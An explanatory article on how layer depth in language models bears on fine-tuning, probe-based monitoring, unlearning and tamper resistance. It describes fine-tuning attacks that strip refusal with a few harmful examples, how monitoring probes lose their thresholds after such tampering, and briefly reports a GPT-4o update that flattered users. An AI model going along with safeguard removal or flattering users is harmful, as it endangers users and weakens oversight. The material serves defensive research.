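# Layer depth in language models: what it implies for fine-tuning, monitoring and tamper resistance

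## Layers, fine-tuning, probes and open weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, in sequence. The layers share a structure, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have reported that recalling facts, reproducing memorized passages, refusing harmful requests and expressing character traits each depend on some layers more than on others.

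Depth here means a layer's position in the stack. Models have different numbers of layers, so relative depth (a layer's number divided by the total) makes them easier to compare. It runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-14B has 48, so layer 16 is halfway through the first and a third of the way through the second. Early, middle and late layers are roughly the first, second and last thirds of the stack.

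If refusal sits in a language model's middle layers, someone who wants to remove, monitor or preserve it may be able to target those layers. Whether this works depends on how layers pass information along and on who holds the weights.

### The residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the update in a form that simplifies to:

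h_l = h_(l-1) + attention_l + MLP_l

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, and h_0 is the token's starting vector. The attention block computes its addition from h_(l-1), and the MLP block computes its own from the sum of h_(l-1) and that addition. In a 32-layer model, the final vector is therefore the starting vector plus 64 additions, and the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose main effect, for any given input, is to change how heavily each addition counts.

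Attention moves information between positions. In the text "The capital of Peru is", the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "Peru" only through attention. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can see. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values at those positions. The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector into a much wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result back down to the original size. Barez and colleagues describe attention as routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as transforming it and often retrieving factual knowledge.

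Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which makes it harder to locate the source of a behaviour. Whatever layer 10 adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a signal that a researcher can read at layer 20 may have come from any earlier layer. A late layer can also add a vector that outweighs the earlier contributions, so a clear signal can persist through most of the model's layers without affecting the output.

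### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning. For each batch of examples, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

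In full fine-tuning every weight may move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has since become standard. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves an original weight matrix W_0 as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W = W_0 + BA

If W_0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W_0 and run the result like any other model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut a saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

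Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what LoRA's small matrices could store. Applying LoRA only to the attention blocks worked less well than applying it only to the MLP blocks, even with about the same number of trainable parameters.

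Breaking a safeguard takes far less data than that storage limit allows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, put the number of harmful examples that can remove a model's refusal at ten to a hundred. A result about refusal is therefore unlikely to understate the threat merely because the attacker used LoRA.

Either method can also be applied to only some of the layers. A researcher freezes the others, meaning that training leaves their weights unchanged. For comparison, Hu and colleagues include a GPT-2 model in which training changed only the last two layers.

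### Probes, AUROC and attack success rate

Fine-tuning changes a model. A probe only reads one. It is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations, most often the residual stream at one layer, and estimates whether some property is present, for instance whether a request is harmful. A linear probe is the simplest version:

score = w·h_l + b

The vector w holds one learned number for each entry of h_l, and b is a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects h_l for many labelled examples and fits w and b so that positive examples score high and negative ones score low. The operator then picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more innocent ones.

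*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this family that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. The team trained them to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one fixed layer in the middle of the model. The linear version averages the score over all the tokens in a prompt. Because the model already computes its activations to answer, the operator pays only for the probe's own arithmetic. Having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same classification, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

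Researchers usually grade a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for research but can mislead an operator. Suppose three harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5, three harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 2.5. The probe makes no mistakes. If fine-tuning the model then lowers every score by 3, the ranking is still perfect and AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags nothing. Lee and colleagues saw a less extreme form of this when they trained a probe on the original model and applied it to versions that had been harmfully fine-tuned. Across 72 test conditions, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but with the original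 threshold, accuracy was 0.60 or lower in 49 of them.

The common measure of a model's outward behaviour is attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an answer. Researchers usually leave that to another model acting as judge, which sometimes makes mistakes. If the true rate is 10%, and the judge recognizes 90% of real successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes, the reported rate is 18%.

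The number of attempts also affects the attack success rate. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack works 1% of the time on each independent attempt, so an attacker allowed 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, and one allowed 400 succeeds about 98% of the time. A judge's errors can also differ between models, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how this can bias a comparison of two systems' safety. Attack success rates are most informative within one experiment, where the judge, the requests and the number of attempts stay the same.

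A response that doesn't refuse a harmful request can still be harmless because it is vague or full of warnings. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests both for explicit refusal and with Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. The two scores differed on 9,653 responses. In 92% of these cases, the response contained no recognizable refusal, but Llama-Guard rated it safe. A fall in refusals therefore does not by itself show a rise in harmful answers, and experiments that report both are more informative than those that report only one.

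### What developers, operators and publishers control

Three kinds of people might act on a finding about depth, though one company may be all three. A developer who wants to change a model holds its weights and can alter any layer. If training one set of layers fails to remove a behaviour, the developer can return to the saved checkpoint and try another set. Nobody is working against the developer, so depth mostly affects efficiency and side effects.

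An operator runs the model on its own machines, and users send text and get text back through a website or a programming interface. The operator can't control what users type, but it can read the residual stream at every layer of every request, choose where to attach a probe, block a response, and retrain the probe later.

Some operators also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the operator trains the model and hosts the result. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement by mixing harmful demonstrations into ordinary task data. Because the operator controls the training run, it can forbid changes to chosen layers. Operators already choose most training settings for their customers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three settings a customer can adjust: the number of passes over the data, the adapter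 size and a multiplier on the learning rate. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, the reference page for its Tinker training service, lists settings that include the LoRA rank and switches for training the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and the final output matrix. Neither service lets customers choose individual layers.

OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and its remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. On hosted services that still offer fine-tuning, freezing layers restrains only people who have no other copy of the weights. For example, one of the models in Tinker's documentation is Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download, so a customer who found a layer frozen there could train the same model elsewhere.

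A defender who publishes open weights has all of a developer's powers before release and almost none afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what is lost. Users can switch off any filter that ships with the model and fine-tune the weights however they like. The publisher cannot monitor them centrally or take the model back. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

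An open-weight defender can't stop people from changing any layer of a model, and a licence term against it would bind only those who pose no threat. The defender can, however, shape the weights before release so that later tampering takes more work. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive changes by someone who holds the weights. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can aim only to make tampering sufficiently onerous, not to prevent it. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore of little use unless it specifies how much data, training or money tampering would take.

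### Three inferences from depth

Each of these people can start from the same premise and draw a different conclusion.

1. The behaviour is found at layer L, so remove it at L. A developer who accepts this will train or edit that layer, and will expect L to predict how easily fine-tuning removes the behaviour.
2. The behaviour is found at layer L, so read it at L. An operator who accepts this will attach the probe there.
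3. The behaviour is found at layer L, so protect it at L. A fine-tuning provider will freeze that layer, and a publisher of open weights will try to harden it before release.

None of the three conclusions follows from the premise alone. Barez and colleagues caution that experimentally confirming a mechanism inside a model doesn't automatically give control over the corresponding behaviour. One reason is that other parts of the network can take over the function of a disabled part.

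Each inference requires a different extra assumption. Removing a behaviour by changing layer L works only if the other layers cannot supply it afterwards. Reading the behaviour at L requires a signal that is clear there and keeps its form when the model or its users change. The behaviour need not originate at L, because the residual stream carries information onward and a later layer may serve just as well. The inference about reading is therefore the easiest to justify, and the exact location may matter least for it.

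Protection at L requires the most because every change available to an attacker must fail, including changes to layers that no experiment had connected with the behaviour, whereas a developer needs only one change that works. Lee and colleagues describe the usual response to a localization result as "protecting the place that was found", and they distinguish finding where a model computes a behaviour from showing that anyone can defend it there.

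## What it means to say that a behaviour sits at a certain depth

Researchers have at least five ways of reaching a claim such as "refusal sits at layer 15". They look for the layer where a probe can read a property, where patching (copying activations from one run into another) changes the behaviour, where fine-tuning changes the model, where an edit works best, or where deleting a layer does the most damage.

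These measurements often identify different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares two ways of locating emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers. The first, a probe, was most accurate at the last layer. The second, steering, is related to patching and adds a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards an emotion. It worked best between layers 17 and 20 and did almost nothing in the last three layers. In the two other models tested, the probe was most accurate at relative depths of 0.81 and 0.29.

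### Where a probe can read a property

Researchers can use probes to locate a property by training one on the residual stream at each layer and comparing their accuracy. High accuracy at a layer shows that the information is present there, but the residual stream may have carried it from an earlier layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore looks for the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, on the reasoning that the model builds the concept there and only carries it forward afterwards.

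A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. It may memorize which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives each word a random label. A probe that also does well on this task is memorizing. Lee and colleagues compared their probe for harmful requests with a classifier that used only which words each prompt contained, and nothing from the model. That classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.84.

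A probe may detect real information that plays no part in the behaviour. Lee and colleagues also probed three base models with no refusal training. Probes on these models separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from them. The base models therefore already represented the distinction before any training to refuse.

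To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this with models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could recover how many brackets were open at each point, even on sequences unlike the training data, but deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

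*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It splits the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few components. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which features the model used.

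### Where patching changes the behaviour

Patching intervenes in the model, so it can show that an activation affects the output. Causal tracing runs the same model on a clean prompt and a noisy version of it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. The model completes the clean prompt with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and records how much of the lost probability returns.

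Cross-checkpoint patching runs the same text through a fine-tuned model and the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. At a chosen layer l, the researcher overwrites the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the earlier checkpoint's at every token position, then lets the remaining layers run. The researcher repeats this for each new token the model generates.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, point out that this is the same as running a spliced model:

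predecessor's layers 1 to l, then fine-tuned layers l+1 to L

Here L is the total number of layers. The two are equivalent because layer l+1's only input is the residual stream from layer l. Its attention block can read other positions, but the researcher has overwritten those too, so nothing computed by the fine-tuned model's first l layers can reach the output. If the researcher patches only some positions, the two are no longer equivalent, because later attention blocks can still read the unpatched ones. The difference can be large. In one model that Sharma and Trivedi tested after unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge), patching every position at layer 6 raised accuracy on the removed subject from 0.306 to 0.632, while patching only the last position raised it to just 0.307.

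When the patch is at the last layer, all of the spliced model's layers come from the predecessor. Only the final normalisation and the matrix that turns the residual stream into token probabilities still come from the fine-tuned model, and many LoRA runs leave those unchanged. A full patch at the last layer therefore restores the predecessor's behaviour almost by construction. With no layers replaced, the model behaves like the fine-tuned model. The behaviour has to switch somewhere in between, so a switching point is expected. The informative measurements are how many fine-tuned layers are still running when the behaviour switches and how suddenly it switches.

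The transition depth is the earliest layer at which the patch moves the behaviour halfway back to the predecessor's. Lee and colleagues take the first measured layer at which refusal reaches at least half its level under the last-layer patch. Sharma and Trivedi use the point halfway between the fine-tuned model's rate and the predecessor's. The halfway threshold is a convention, and when Lee and colleagues tried a quarter and three quarters on Llama-3.1-8B, early transitions stayed where they were and late ones moved later. They also didn't test every layer. Two sets of runs on that model put the transition at layers 15 and 17, with no layer tested in between. A difference of a layer or two between published depths may therefore mean nothing.

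A patch can also change behaviour by disrupting the model, so both teams ran controls. Lee and colleagues patched in the clean model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt, and refusal stayed near zero. Sharma and Trivedi replaced the residual stream with an average activation, which stopped models from refusing, but almost all the output was gibberish. If they had counted only refusals, this would have looked like a successful reversal.

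### Where fine-tuning changed the model

A researcher with the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can also compare their activations directly, without intervening on the model. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) did this for 15 models, recording activations on 290 fixed inputs at seven relative depths and comparing them by Procrustes distance. This distance is measured after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. A distance of 0 means the two sets are identical apart from rotation, and the maximum, √2, means they are essentially unrelated.

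In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, the change grew towards the output. It grew more steeply in some models than in others, with the final layer accounting for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

Change during training is usually concentrated in the later layers, possibly because they are closer to the error signal and receive larger updates. Billa tested this explanation by rescaling the updates so that every layer's weights moved by the same proportion, 0.1%, at each step. In small models, the pattern survived in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective when the attention and MLP blocks ran one after the other, but in only 2 of 8 when they ran side by side. In models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, it survived in both designs when they were trained to predict the next token. The pattern therefore depends partly on how training distributes its updates.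 Because it appears for general objectives such as next-token prediction, we can infer little about safety in particular from finding it after a safety fine-tune.

A large change in a layer's weights does not necessarily affect the behaviour under study. Sharma and Trivedi found that the layers whose weights had changed most did not reliably predict the transition depth.

### Where an edit works and where a deletion hurts

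An editing experiment changes the weights of one layer and measures whether the model then behaves as intended. To test how well an edit replaces a fact with a false one, Hase and colleagues use a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A high score at layer 6 shows that editing layer 6 is an effective way to change the answer. The original fact may be stored elsewhere, and Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting the best layer to edit.

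Deletion works in the other direction. The researcher multiplies what a layer adds to the residual stream by a factor α:

h_l = h_(l-1) + α(attention_l + MLP_l)

Setting α to 0 deletes the layer, and values between 0 and 1 weaken it. If refusal disappears, the model needed that layer to refuse. But it may have needed the layer for everything else too, so the experiment means little without a test of an unrelated ability.

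Deleting a layer can also make it look dispensable when it matters, because later layers may make up for the loss (the Hydra effect). *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found this effect in Llama models, but reports a clear drop after removing a concept at a single layer of Gemma-3-12B. A null result from deleting one layer is therefore weaker evidence in some models than in others.

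A change added at one layer can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer changed the activations there, but the effect vanished a few layers later. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output. For similar reasons, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reads a behaviour from one layer but steers it across a block of five. When an intervention at one layer fails, the behaviour may depend on several neighbouring layers together.

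### A worked example with six layers

Suppose a model has six layers, and only two numbers in its residual stream matter for refusal. Layer 1 writes a harm signal h, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Layer 3 reads h and writes a refusal signal r = 2h. The other four layers don't change either number. The model refuses if r is greater than 1 at the output, so it refuses a harmful request, where r = 2, and answers a harmless one, where r = 0.

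Fine-tuning can end refusal in this model in several ways:

- **Damage A:** layer 1 writes 0.4 instead of 1 for harmful requests, so r is only 0.8.
- **Damage B:** the factor in layer 3 falls from 2 to 0.4, so r is 0.4.
- **Damage C:** layer 4 starts subtracting 1.5h from r, which leaves 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

The three damaged models can't be told apart by their outputs, but patching in the original model's state can distinguish them. Under damage A, a patch at layer 1 restores h to 1, and the intact layer 3 turns that into r = 2. Under damage B, a patch at layer 1 or 2 has no effect, because h was already correct and the damaged layer 3 still runs afterwards. The patch has to be at layer 3, where it restores r itself. Under damage C, a patch at layer 3 also fails, because layer 4 then subtracts 1.5 from the restored value, so only a patch at layer 4 works.

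| Model | h for a harmful request | r at the output | Transition depth | AUROC of a probe on h | Harmful requests flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | none | 1 | all |
| Damage A | 0.4 | 0.8 | layer 1 | 1 | none |
| Damage B | 1 | 0.4 | layer 3 | 1 | all |
| Damage C | 1 | 0.5 | layer 4 | 1 | all |

All three runs started from the same model, but their transitions ended up at relative depths of 0.17, 0.5 and 0.67. Transition depth is therefore a property of a pair of checkpoints, the model before and after the attack. Measuring it for one attack does not show where refusal sits in general, because a different attack on the same model may give a different depth.

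A probe on h ranks every prompt correctly in all four models, but damage A lowers its scores, as in the earlier AUROC example, so a threshold of 0.5 misses every harmful request. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix the monitor completely. Under damage B and damage C, the probe flags each harmful request, but the model answers it anyway. This is useful to an operator who wants a signal that still works when refusal fails, but the operator can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the model still refuses.

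The results differ again with the other measurements. Damage A alters only layer 1's weights, yet the activations differ more after layer 3 than after layer 1, because the error of 0.6 in h adds an error of 1.2 in r. Someone comparing activations alone would place most of the change too late. The best repair need not be at the damaged layer either. Raising the factor in layer 3, which was undamaged, from 2 to 6 gives r = 2.4 and restores refusal.

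Deletion is the most misleading test here. In the original model, deleting layer 1 or layer 3 ends refusal, and deleting layer 4 changes nothing. No test of the original model would have shown that layer 4 matters, but damage C works entirely through that layer, and deleting it after damage C restores refusal.

Something like damage C happens in real models. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the answer that unlearning was supposed to remove. After unlearning, the neurons that raised it had lost less influence than the neurons that lowered it had gained. Most of the standard methods they tested had hidden the knowledge and left much of it in place.

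### When a reversal shows localization

If the predecessor's first ten layers bring back its behaviour, fine-tuning did not necessarily make its change only in those layers. It may also have changed the later layers, in ways too weak to overcome the state that the patch supplies. Sharma and Trivedi give this warning under the heading "Inertia is not localization".

The opposite patch can distinguish these cases. It runs the fine-tuned model's layers up to l and the predecessor's layers after that. If the new behaviour appears at about the layer where the original patch removed it, the fine-tuned layers up to that point are enough to produce it. Damage A, B and C all pass this test. With damage B, for example, three damaged layers followed by three original ones give r = 0.4, and the spliced model answers harmful requests.

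Damage D is split between layers 1 and 4. Layer 1 writes h = 0.7 for harmful requests, and layer 4 subtracts 0.7h. Layer 3 therefore produces r = 1.4, and layer 4 reduces it by 0.49 to 0.91, just short of refusal. Patching the original state into the damaged model at layer 1 gives r = 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, so the model refuses and the transition depth is 1. Patching the damaged state into the original model at layer 1 gives r = 1.4, and the model still refuses. Refusal disappears only when the damaged part of the splice includes layer 4. Since neither change is enough on its own, it would be wrong to say "the damage is at layer 1", even though the patch there restores refusal.

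Both patterns occur in practice. In Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, patching in the two directions gave roughly consistent results for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. For sycophancy in Llama-2-7B, however, the opposite patch did not fully produce the fine-tuned behaviour at any layer tested.

### Other meanings of "shallow" and "deep"

Papers on safety training often call it shallow without referring to layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the word for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. To show how much those tokens affect the rest of the response, they made the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead gave safety-trained models the opening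 of a harmful answer, the models continued it more than half the time.

In a fine-tuning attack, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the model's predictions changed most for the same tokens, at the start of the response. They then changed the training objective to penalize large changes in the predictions for the first five tokens. In a full run of the attack, the success rate was 4.6% with this penalty, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. Like freezing layers, the penalty helps only a company that controls the training run.

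Token depth and layer depth are independent. Every token of a response passes through every layer, so a refusal that depends entirely on the first five tokens could come from early, middle or late layers. Evidence that safety is a few tokens deep is therefore not evidence that it sits near the network's output. Qi and colleagues note that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as survival under later fine-tuning.

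Research on forgetting also distinguishes shallow from deep forgetting. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) studies image classifiers that learn one task after another. It measures shallow forgetting as the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, and deep forgetting as the drop in the accuracy of a fresh linear probe trained on the network's last-layer features. If only the network's own accuracy has fallen, the features still contain the information but the output layer no longer uses it properly. *FG-OrIU* (2026) applies a similar test to unlearning by freezing a classifier's features and retraining its output layer. With existing unlearning methods, performance on the supposedly forgotten classes returned to between 15% and 70% of its original level.

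*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), by contrast, calls forgetting deep when a language model also stops producing reasonable paraphrases of the removed text. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) goes back to measuring depth in output tokens. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, and none of them identifies a layer.

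Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by how the model responds to further training, without calling it deep or shallow. They briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on no more examples than the unlearning targeted. If performance on the removed material returns almost to its original level, they call the forgetting reversible. This test is closer to what a publisher of open weights needs to know, though the result depends on how much retraining the tester allows.

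Sometimes a model recovers a fact without being retrained on it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained transformers on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as the fine-tuning continued. Fine-tuning had shifted all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers, but had barely changed the differences between them. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse. As with damage A, the information was intact, but the part of the network that read it was reading the wrong range. The lasting loss came later and more slowly, as the representations of individual facts drifted from their original positions.

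## Facts: where recall is traced and where edits work

Researchers can use facts to directly test the first inference, that the layer where they locate a behaviour is the layer to change. They can trace a fact to a layer, rewrite it at many layers and compare the results.

### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which of a model's internal states carry a fact. In the earlier Space Needle example, adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001, and copying in clean activations partly restored it. Meng and colleagues restored the clean residual stream at one token and one layer at a time.

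A state's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer. If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the fact can be recovered.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

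They then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention blocks. In a further test, they restored an early state but kept the later MLP blocks at that token fixed to their outputs under noise. The lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that their states matter because later MLP blocks process them. Fixing the attention blocks in the same way did not cause a similar loss.

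Meng and colleagues concluded from this that MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers store facts. When the model reaches the end of a subject's name, these blocks add information about the subject to the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### ROME and MEMIT

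To test the idea, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It edits W, the matrix that brings an MLP block's widened vector k back to its original size. ROME treats W as a lookup table, with k as the key and Wk as the value.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the wide vector at its last token over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix in one step:

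W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. If we multiply W_new by k\*, the fraction cancels and the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, but only by this share of the distance:

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The share is close to zero when k has little in common with k\*, so most other subjects keep their facts.

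Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts with rephrasings and questions about similar subjects. On 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL, editing made the false answer more likely than the true one for essentially all of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrasings. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did nearly as well on rephrasings (87.9%), but left the true answer more likely for only 40.4% of the similar subjects. Across the layers they tried, ROME edits carried over to rephrasings best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as confirmation that tracing had located where the model stores facts.

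ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT to insert many at once. MEMIT calculates the total change needed and spreads it across the range of MLP layers that tracing identifies as important. It edits the lowest layer first and recomputes the keys after each step because, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, an edit to one MLP block changes the input to every later one.

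Researchers still choose layers for MEMIT by tracing. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models, and reports that in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The location also depends on the kind of knowledge. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the formulas and descriptions of rules to layers 2–4, and instances of the same rules to layers 13–15. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the peak for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris was at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. The peak for a single prompt is therefore an unreliable guide to where the model stores a fact.

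### Whether tracing predicts a good edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages and found that the typical tracing peak was close to the layer where the typical edit worked best. Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their tracing peak elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

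At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression that used only the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variance mainly because edits at the last layer fail. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. These high scores may have left little for tracing to predict, but tracing did hardly better on rephrased prompts, where success varied more. On those prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

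To test whether replacing a fact was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it had given under noise, and a task they call Fact Forcing. They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and a constrained form of fine-tuning on either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing results explained at most a further 3.2%.

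That maximum came from Fact Forcing, which trains the model to answer "Seattle" even when noise hides the words "Space Needle", the same input and goal as in causal tracing. Tracing added 2.7 points when the researchers fine-tuned one layer and 3.2 when they fine-tuned five, but less than 1 with ROME or MEMIT. Strengthening a fact has the same goal but no noise, and tracing added at most 1.1 points there, so the link seems to come from the noisy input. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

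The study also tested several possible explanations for the missing link between tracing and editing success. If facts are spread thinly over many layers, an edit to any of them would change part of the fact, and tracing could not identify the best layers to edit. But among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. Editing the same number of layers as the trace had restored didn't help, and neither did replacing causal tracing with a method that sets activations to zero and measures the damage.

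Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 10 to 14 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score for "Paris", then "Paris" outscores "Seattle" by 8 to 5, even though layer 6 had nothing to do with the original fact. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

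This is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer would work. If that conjecture is right, knowing which layer stores a fact should help little in choosing where to edit it. The two teams disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of layers barely affects a transformer, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do serious damage. Hase and colleagues leave the override hypothesis for others to test.

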